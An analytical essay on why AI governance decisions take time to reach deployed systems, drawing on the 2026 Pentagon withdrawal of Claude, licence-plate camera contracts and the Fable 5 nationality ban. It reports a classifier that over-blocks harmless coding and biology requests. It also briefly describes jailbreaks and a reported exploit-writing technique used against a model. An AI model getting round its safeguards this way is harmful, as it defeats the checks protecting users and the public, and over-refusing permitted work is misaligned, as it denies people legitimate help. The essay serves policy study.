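# The gap between an AI governance decision and its implementation

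## The steps from a decision to a changed system

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts and company rules that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it covers systems already in use. A regulator may find that a hiring tool discriminates, a government may want its agencies to drop a supplier, or a company may discover a fault in a model it has already sold. Each can then order a correction, which here means any change to a system in use: a restriction, a repair, a rollback to an earlier version or a withdrawal. Someone must then carry out the order, often at a different organisation.

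Suppose a national benefits agency announces on 1 March that it has stopped using an AI model to flag applications for fraud. On 2 March, one regional office is still receiving fraud flags because its case-management software comes from a contractor that pays for the model through its own account, and nobody has told the contractor about the decision. The system's declared state, meaning its status according to the order, contract or announcement, is "withdrawn". Its effective state, meaning how it behaves and who can still use it, is that the model still scores applicants in one region. Nobody at the agency has lied, since headquarters staff did lose access. This is partial implementation, a correction that reaches some users, versions, regions or ways of access but misses others.

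Getting from the announcement to a changed system takes six steps. The first is the decision, which binds nobody until someone turns it into a written order. The order has to name its target precisely, because an order against "the fraud model" leaves open whether it covers a newer version, or the same model doing a slightly different job. The next step depends on contracts, because the agency can instruct its contractor only as far as their agreement allows, and the contractor is in the same position towards its own suppliers. For this reason *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling incidents with advanced models, advises developers to agree with their customers beforehand that the developer may restrict a model or shut it down.

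A new contract changes people's rights but not the software. Someone with administrator rights still has to give a technical instruction, such as cancelling an access key, taking a model off a menu or stopping a server. Access can outlast the legal right to it, as it did during the Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the interval between legal revocation and the actual halt "an unmanaged exposure under current approaches". The paper sets out a legal and technical design for controlling AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. In this design, a timestamped record links the legal act to the halt so that anyone can measure the interval. Revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, because an agent may have passed its access on to sub-agents.

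The instruction must then take effect on every running copy of the model, since providers commonly run a large model on many machines in several parts of the world. Finally, someone checks whether it worked by sending a request that should fail or by reading the logs to see whether use has stopped.

### Who controls each step

Whoever has authority over the system makes the decision and writes the order, however the model reaches its users. From the contract onwards, control depends on how the model is delivered. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its rules for general-purpose models lists four routes: APIs, cloud services, integration into applications, and downloads. An API lets other software send requests to a model on its provider's servers. A download delivers the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

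| Step | Maker's own API | Cloud company | Another firm's product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract change | Maker and customer | Cloud company with customer, and with maker | Product firm with customer, and with each host | Often only a licence |
| Technical instruction | Maker | Cloud company | Product firm, host or customer's administrator | Whoever runs the copy |
| Change on every running copy | Maker | Cloud company, region by region | Each host | Each holder separately |
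| Check | Maker, from its own logs | Cloud company or customer | Product firm for its menu, host for its servers | The holder |

The maker can do nearly everything alone on its own API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says that for routine retirements the company gives at least 60 days' notice, and that after the retirement date every request to the old model returns an error. Customers can also export a record of which of their access keys still call an outgoing model. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications built on hosted models, notes that customers cannot put off the change by keeping the old version, as a programmer could with an outdated software library. This makes the maker's API the easiest place to carry out a correction, but procedures for doing so are still patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that providers can apply while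 a model runs, looked for documented ways to slow, suspend, retire or end access and found four vendors that offered them, all only in part.

Cloud companies also run AI models that other companies make. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells many makers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each maker's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. Makers cannot enter those accounts or see the logs or customers' prompts. To switch off Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic therefore has to ask AWS to do it, then rely on AWS or AWS's customers to learn whether it has happened.

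The retirement of Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, shows how far apart shutdown dates can be across platforms. Anthropic ended it on 20 April 2026 on the platforms it operates itself. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* page set the shutdown there for 23 August. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page gives 10 September for eleven of its regions, 13 November for five more and 27 November for central Canada, 221 days after Anthropic's own date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026, has an end date of 8 April 2027 on AWS's Bedrock. Even after such a date, AWS allows for a customer to keep access through a private arrangement with the model's maker. Nobody had ordered these models off the market, and the companies were giving customers time to move, so the gaps are not failures. An emergency order would presumably be carried out faster, but each company would still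 have to act on its own servers.

The company that bills a customer for an AI model is not always the company that runs it. A customer who buys Claude through AWS may be using Bedrock, which AWS runs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* page describes a separate service in which Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles login and billing. An order to "cut off Claude on AWS" could therefore require action from both companies.

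The chain gets longer again when a model sits inside another firm's product. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot offers Claude models, which GitHub says are hosted by AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft manage the infrastructure it runs on, and GitHub sends no customer prompts to Moonshot, so an order addressed to Moonshot would not by itself change anything in Copilot. GitHub also lets a customer organisation restrict which models its members can use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that each party in such a supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages itself.

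Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its developer has almost no way to switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall weights after release, and that anyone can keep running, sharing and modifying them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that no central party can monitor their use, so nobody can check every copy or correct it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan and call restrictions on them largely unenforceable. A government can still forbid its own staff to run a copy, or order a cloud company to stop hosting one, but each order affects only the copies held by the party that receives it.

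### Measuring what a correction leaves behind

Four quantities describe the gap between the declared and the effective state. The first, coverage, is the share of the targeted use that a correction stops at the point where it acts. AWS guidance on blocking models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a case of incomplete coverage. An administrator can block the versions that AWS offers through its managed services, but those controls do not apply to copies that staff have imported or run directly on rented machines.

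A bypass route lets a restricted use continue after the restriction, for example through another supplier, another agency or an existing copy. Some customers have one ready before any order arrives. Anthropic tells customers that they can run Claude on more than one platform and "fail over" between them, moving work to the second platform when the first stops responding. This protects against outages, but it would work just as well against a block on only one platform.

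Correction latency is the time from when a problem starts to when its correction takes effect, and it has several stages. Residual use is use that the correction targets but that continues after the correction is declared.

In a simplified example, people try to use a system 1,000 times every day, and the problem begins on the day of the order. Nothing changes for 30 days. Then a restriction takes effect with 90% coverage, so it blocks 900 uses a day and misses 100. A fifth of the blocked uses, or 180, return through bypass routes, so residual use is 100 + 180 = 280 a day.

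Over 180 days, there are 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 uses before the restriction and 150 × 280 = 42,000 after it, for a total of 72,000. Without the order there would have been 180,000, so the order cut use by 60%, rather than the 100% the announcement implied.

The same calculation works for other numbers. With *U* uses a day, a period of *T* days, latency *L*, coverage *c* and a share *b* of blocked uses that return:

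Total residual use = *U* × [*L* + (*T* − *L*) × (1 − *c* × (1 − *b*))]

Of the 72,000 uses in the example, 30,000 come from the delay, 15,000 from gaps in coverage and 27,000 from bypass routes. Closing every bypass route would reduce the total the most, to 45,000. Full coverage would reduce it to 60,000, because a fifth of the newly blocked uses would return through bypass routes, and halving the delay to 15 days would reduce it to 61,200. An official who could fix only one thing might still choose the missing 10% of coverage, because that gap is the visible one. The ranking depends on the invented figures, and if the delay were 90 days, it would matter most.

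Residual use counts uses without weighing their harm. Using a model to approve a loan adds one to the total, and so does using it to draft a letter. The count also excludes damage already done. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what withdrawn systems leave behind, argues that a model's biased decisions, and workflows that depend on the model, can persist after an organisation has removed it. In the benefits example, switching off the system in the last regional office would bring residual use to zero, but every wrongly flagged application would still be marked as suspect.

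### The odds that everyone acts

Political scientists studied this kind of chain long before anyone applied it to software. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973, examines why a US Economic Development Administration programme in Oakland achieved so little. It looks only at how the policy was carried out, not at how it was made or funded. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation* page, the book argues that a programme passes through a series of decision points and needs a "clearance", an agreement to go ahead, at each. Even if each clearance is likely, the chance of getting all of them falls sharply as their number grows.

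If a correction needs ten parties to act, and each is 95% likely to act on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fourteen parties, it drops below 50%. This calculation assumes that no one opposes the correction or is especially incompetent.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the calculation assumes each party is asked only once, whereas real officials ask again. If each of the ten parties is asked twice, and the two answers are independent, the chance that a given party refuses both times is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance that all ten agree is then 0.9975¹⁰, or about 0.975. Bowen also suggested that officials could bundle several clearances into one, reduce the policy so that it needs fewer, or start a bandwagon in which each agreement makes the next more likely. Bundling ten clearances into five, each still with a 95% chance of agreement, raises the chance of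 getting them all on the first try from 0.60 to 0.77.

Both results depend heavily on their assumptions. The figure of 0.60 holds only if the parties succeed or fail independently. If all ten were waiting for the same legal opinion, they would act together or not at all, and the chance of full success would be 0.95. Bowen's 0.975 assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A supplier who forgot may well act on a reminder, but one who lacks the legal right to cut off a customer will still lack it next month. If second tries work only half the time, the figure falls to 0.78. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) reviews the whole dispute and concludes that the supposed proof of failure depends on its assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The 95% used here has no empirical basis either and is only an illustration.

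Bowen's calculation also doesn't account for delays. In 40% of cases at least one party misses the first date, and use can continue while someone follows up with them. Suppose nothing changes in the system with 1,000 uses a day until a second try succeeds 30 days later. Total use over the 180 days then rises from 72,000 to 93,600, and the cut shrinks from 60% to 48%. The correction still counts as a success by Bowen's measure, although the delay has removed a fifth of its effect.

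Both calculations also treat anything short of full agreement as failure. This suits the steps on a single route, where a missing technical instruction leaves all the earlier work without effect, but it is poorly suited to several routes taken together. If ten hosts each carry a tenth of the use and each is 95% likely to switch the model off, the chance that all ten do so is 0.60, but on average 95% of the use stops. For a model that people reach by many routes, partial implementation is therefore more likely than complete failure.

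## When the contract ends and the access continues

In 2026 the US military spent about seven months removing Claude from systems its staff used every day. Journalists obtained several of the internal orders and two courts examined the dispute, so outsiders can compare the announcements with the military's continued use of Claude.

Claude reached the military through other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner was Palantir, a defence technology company. The BBC describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

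In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to WKNO's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Officials replied that law and Pentagon policy already prohibited those uses, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions.

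### From the ban to the last deadline

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but in the same post he gave "Agencies like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months and immediately barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

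The two halves of that announcement conflicted. A contractor such as Palantir could not break off all dealings with Anthropic and also keep Claude running for the Pentagon until August. Anthropic replied that the law let the department restrict Claude's use only in its own contracts. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), officials later narrowed the ban to those contracts.

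The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and sources told reporters that the military was using Claude in the war. CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that Claude's main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. The phase-out allowed this use and would continue to allow it for months, although Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, treated it as a failure of the ban.

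Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered every unit to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which moved the deadline Hegseth had set from 27 August to 2 September. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Exempted use could continue past the phase-out, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

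On 26 March Lin (2026), the federal judge hearing Anthropic's case in California, blocked the ban and the designation until a final ruling, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by ordinary lawful means. She delayed her order by seven days. As the delay ended on 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that moved the deadline again, allowing a new 180 days until 29 September. The one important change was that Davies no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk. She probably wanted to base the removal on the department's freedom to choose its suppliers, which the judge had not restricted, but the department did not answer Breaking Defense's questions.

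Passing the order down took more than half of the new period. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after Davies's memo. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, another 49 days later, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, but any contractor that first learned of the removal date from the July letter had 54 days to do what Davies had allowed 180 days for.

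The courts disagreed. On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, Lin gave final judgment mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misapplied the procurement law behind the designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

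Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contracts, while the California judgment against the wider federal restrictions stands (MeriTalk). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

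On 5 October, six days after the last deadline for withdrawal, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

### What kept Claude in place

Replacing a model is quicker than replacing what people have built around it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it simple to take one model out and install another. But Maven contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, two people familiar with the system told Reuters in a report published by Military Times. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the department, developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

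Users had also learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that staff might trust a new model too readily during the switch, because they would be checking for Claude's mistakes and the new model would make different ones. This makes a fast switch risky in work such as choosing military targets.

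New software also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that it could take 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system. That is two to three times the 180 days Davies allowed. If the department's October statement is true, the whole withdrawal took at most 220 days, so Saunders's estimate was too long for this case.

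Two things probably shortened the delay in replacing the model. Palantir could put another model inside Maven, which the military had already approved, and this is a smaller change than replacing Maven itself. The Pentagon had also started on alternatives early. xAI had won approval for classified work in the week of the ban, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Certification would have caused a longer delay if the Pentagon had started looking for a replacement only after the order.

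The war made any interruption more damaging. Even before the ban, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were behind on specialised government uses. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other products. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was then processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI.

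Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied but resented it. One official said staff were using Excel to search large datasets by hand, which Claude had previously done for them, and that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

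Such a bet can be sensible for the office that makes it. Suppose switching takes 100 days of staff time if the office starts now and 130 if it rushes at the end, and that a settlement would make the switch unnecessary. If the office puts the chance of a settlement at 30%, it can expect to spend 0.7 × 130 = 91 days on average by waiting, which is less than 100. With these invented figures, waiting takes less staff time on average whenever the chance of a settlement is above about 23%.

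Staff had reason to guess in that range. A judge had blocked the original ban within a month, and in April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held talks at the White House about working together on its new Mythos model. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also been closer to a deal than outsiders knew. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Every sign that a leader might reverse an order makes it easier for the people below to delay carrying it out.

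### Agencies that switched within days

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, told employees on the day of Trump's post that it had blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration withdrew Anthropic's models from USAi, its service for offering AI models to other agencies. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. A spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* said that roughly 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding and that moving them had "proceeded easily". They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and were testing xAI's Grok.

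StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, serves thousands of staff, who use it to summarise, draft and translate. A source with direct knowledge of the chatbot told FedScoop that officials would remove Claude from it, and that the ban showed they were right to build it on several models.

These accounts help to separate the causes of the Pentagon's delay. Treasury engineers used Claude Code, as many Pentagon developers did, so attachment to a good coding tool cannot explain seven months. StateChat also runs with Palantir's software, so Palantir's involvement cannot explain them either. The Pentagon differed in having only one model on its classified networks when the ban came, and in having built wartime work around it. Michael himself later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". (A later section takes up the use of several suppliers as a preparation.)

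The comparison has limits. The Treasury spokesman was speaking within days of a presidential order and had a strong incentive to call the move easy. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude, so it had little to remove. NASA, which had a pilot chatbot running on Claude and a second one planned, said it would use the six months.

A quick announcement could also miss some uses of Claude. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' published lists of AI uses for 2025 and found Claude or Anthropic in about half, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity product from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock. When the department suspended "Claude for Government" on 3 March, that wording did not cover the model inside Andesite's product. The regional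 benefits office in the first section's example was in the same position.

Some agencies cut off access without making a final decision. The Department of Health and Human Services "temporarily disabled" Claude for its staff and told its divisions to look for alternatives but not to make changes yet. In August Lin ruled against Anthropic on one of its claims because she found no final decision at that department or at Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, although staff there had lost at least some of their access.

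### Conflicting accounts of the end

By September the Pentagon's leaders were describing the withdrawal differently from people who worked with its systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports what Michael told journalists on 10 September. The BBC's account comes from former defence officials, contractors and others familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI, several of them unnamed. A Marine Corps colonel had earlier told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

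| Date | Speaker | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Marine Corps colonel, in Rozouvan and Barton | The Corps will not use Claude in Maven |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, in Vincent | Maven moved "months ago"; about 90% of the transition done; the rest due by the end of the month |
| 5 October | Pentagon official, to the BBC | The department has ceased using Anthropic's products |
| Published with the 5 October statement | Several people familiar with the matter, to the BBC | Claude in use "as recently as last week", including in operations against Iran |

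The accounts of Maven conflict less than they first appear to. The BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and that analysts used it there, but the report doesn't say when, and one source was describing a demonstration from earlier in the year. They also said Claude had been used in the previous week for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations, but they didn't name the platform. Claude could have been removed from Maven months before and still have been used for such work in the systems that Michael counted as unfinished.

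The accounts are harder to reconcile on how much Claude was still being used. Several people told the BBC it was still "widely used", but Michael had put the transition at 90% complete three weeks earlier. He did not say what the 90% measured. If 90 of 100 systems had moved and the remaining ten handled 40% of all requests, both descriptions would be fair. Michael was also defending his own department's decision, and some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may have known about daily use only second-hand.

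Whether any of this use broke the rules depends on the date. Use up to 29 September fell within Davies's latest phase-out period, including the month after the late-August deadline Hegseth had publicly announced. The BBC measured the delay from August and found no explanation for it, but Davies's second memo accounts for most of it. Taken literally, "last week" in a report of Monday 5 October means 28 September to 4 October. Use on the Monday or Tuesday of that week was allowed, but from Wednesday onwards it would have needed an exemption.

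The public record does not show which it was. No official has published when staff last used Claude or said whether Davies granted any exemptions. MeriTalk received the same one-sentence statement as the BBC, so its report confirms that the department made the claim but adds no evidence for it. The statement mentions only the department, so it is also unclear whether it covers contractors, who had been reporting their own use through an online form. Lin's judgment cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, began using Mythos around April. If those reports are right, one part of the Pentagon adopted a new Anthropic model while the rest was removing the old ones.

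### City contracts and licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety supplies US cities with cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and store them in a database that police can search. In August 2025, after a state audit found that Flock had let federal border officers search Illinois data, Evanston, Illinois, gave notice to end its contract and ordered the cameras shut down. Flock removed most of them, then reinstalled them in September without the city's permission. Evanston sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras until Flock removed them again.

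In Mountain View, California, the contract was still in force, and city policy limited which outside agencies could search the city's data. In early 2026, the police department found that settings in the Flock system had let agencies search without the approval the policy required. Access was officially restricted but open in practice until someone inspected the settings. The police chief had the cameras switched off that February.

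Both cities are far smaller and simpler customers than the Pentagon, with no classified networks and few workflows to rebuild, so dependence on the product explains little of what went wrong there. Evanston had ended the agreement, but the company still controlled the equipment. In Mountain View, the software's settings did not match the limit set in policy.

### Who holds the contract and who holds the switch

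A customer's leaders or purchasing office, or the supplier, can usually end a contract, but ending access falls to whoever has administrator rights or owns the equipment. Where one organisation can do both, the gap between them can shrink to hours, as it did at the Office of Personnel Management. Hegseth could end the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic in a single post, but the instructions to remove Claude had to come from Palantir, cloud companies and administrators in many separate commands.

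Anthropic could not have given those instructions for them. In March Michael had warned that the company might shut off Claude during a military operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's influence over training and future updates. A maker in this position can refuse to supply the next version, but the present one keeps working. The position is different when the maker runs the model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the government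 restricted those two models through export controls in June 2026.

If the contract ends before the access does, the system keeps running but the supplier's duties lapse, unless the contract says they survive. Nobody may then be obliged to fix faults, keep logs or help remove the system. Hegseth avoided this by requiring Anthropic to continue its services during the phase-out, and Amodei had already offered to help move the department to another supplier. The Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's own lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and their account is the better evidence. By that account, both the contracts and the access continued after the announcement.

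The Department of Health and Human Services instead switched Claude off while its agreement was still in place, so it could restore the service or call on the supplier for help. But ending access first means staff lose the tool at once, and a department that did this during a war would need a replacement ready.

A contract can also set a limit that neither side can enforce technically. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was one such limit because the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use on its systems. The ban depended on the Pentagon's good faith, just as Mountain View's policy depended on settings in Flock's software.

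The party that can end access also bears the burden of ending it. Palantir had to rebuild software, Pentagon developers lost their agents, and Flock lost a customer, while any benefit from the decision went mainly to those who made it. A leader who cannot end access directly therefore needs leverage over the party that can, such as a payment due only after removal, or a right to enter the system and remove the access. Evanston had neither available in September 2025, and its workers covered the cameras.

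## Restrictions that reach only part of a system, or too much of it

Whoever can restrict an AI system still has to choose where to apply the restriction, such as to a user account, a region, an app, a feature or a model version. The restriction stops only the requests that pass through that point. If a company turns off image editing only in its phone app, people can still edit images on its website.

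The point where a restriction is applied also determines what the provider can see. An account shows who pays, a network address shows roughly where a request comes from, and the text shows what the user asked for. In 2026 one government restricted two models by their users' citizenship, and one court restricted an image generator by the consent and home country of the people pictured, but the provider can't see any of those facts at any of these points.

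### Five kinds of restriction

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a list of ways to limit a model after release, sorted into five kinds. They adapted many of the items from an appendix by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. Companies have since put several items on the list into practice.

**User-based restrictions** block particular accounts, groups or network addresses, or admit only users on an approved list. They work only if the provider can recognise the user. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but a banned user can return undetected through another firm's application unless that firm checks identities and shares the results. An approved list identifies accounts rather than the people using them. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer decides against leaving a dangerous model available to trusted customers because attackers could break into their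 accounts.

**Frequency limits** cap the number of prompts an hour, or the number of users or applications. The provider only has to count these, so it can impose a cap before anyone knows who is misusing the model or how. Caps suit harms that grow with volume, such as automated disinformation, but do little when a single answer can cause the damage. Users can also get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. With a limit of 20 prompts an hour, someone with 50 accounts can still send 1,000.

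With **capability restrictions**, a provider filters a model's answers, limits how much text it can handle at once, stops customers from retraining it, or tries to train a dangerous ability out of it. Filtering requires the provider to recognise the ability in a request or an answer, so it misses whatever users manage to disguise. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability, so a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can bring the ability back. Filters have improved a lot since 2023. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange as it happens and block the main model from answering if the request looks dangerous.

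**Use-case restrictions** forbid using a model for certain purposes, such as high-stakes applications. Purpose is hard to recognise because it is often missing from the text. A request to find the flaws in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. The provider therefore has to know its customers, and it misses those who lie. It can avoid this problem by limiting the tools a model can reach, which works whatever the user intends.

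**Shutdown** requires the provider to identify only the model itself, in every version and on every host. It does not reach copies outside the provider's control, and it stops all lawful use along with the rest. O'Brien and colleagues warned that it could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They also noted that two early shutdowns, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's science model Galactica, came within three days of launch, before much depended on them. But a new model can now have many users. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, when the model was three days old and, according to the company, already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

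### A ban by nationality

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to the public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack.

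Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, and the government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei resisted. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

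The order was a user-based restriction based on nationality, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that same evening. Its other models stayed available.

A rough substitute, such as blocking foreign network addresses, would not have satisfied the order. It would have missed a French engineer working in Boston, who is a foreign national, and blocked an American on holiday in Paris, who is not. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests come from software rather than from a person who logs in, and that a company's internal tool or AI agent may call the model on behalf of any employee. To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of its customers' staff as well as its own.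 The firm calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details of the concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that holding every company to this standard would halt almost all new releases. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

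Outsiders also disagreed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that it shut out the British along with everyone else. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

The published evidence on this particular technique favours Anthropic. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, which would mean that the order withheld very little from an attacker willing to use another model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the result, but the government has not published a competing account. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed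 that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Waiting until then would be too late. But this is a reason to restrict those abilities for all users, regardless of nationality. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one, and the order as written would have allowed it. Officials presumably restricted access by nationality because export controls were the power they had available.

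The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group that Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because so few organisations used it that officials could approve them by name. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

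By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions.

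Anthropic could not tell whether a user was a foreigner. Each stage replaced that question with one Anthropic could answer, since it could tell whether an organisation was on an approved list and could usually tell whether a request resembled the Amazon technique.

### Grok's image limits

xAI's chatbot Grok has several entrances. People can address its public account on the social network X, open a chatbot inside X, use a separate phone app, or go to the Grok website. On 29 December 2025 xAI launched a feature for editing photographs, and users quickly turned it on real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, checked a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over the next 11 days and judged 65% of them to be sexualised. From this it estimated a total of about 3 million, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

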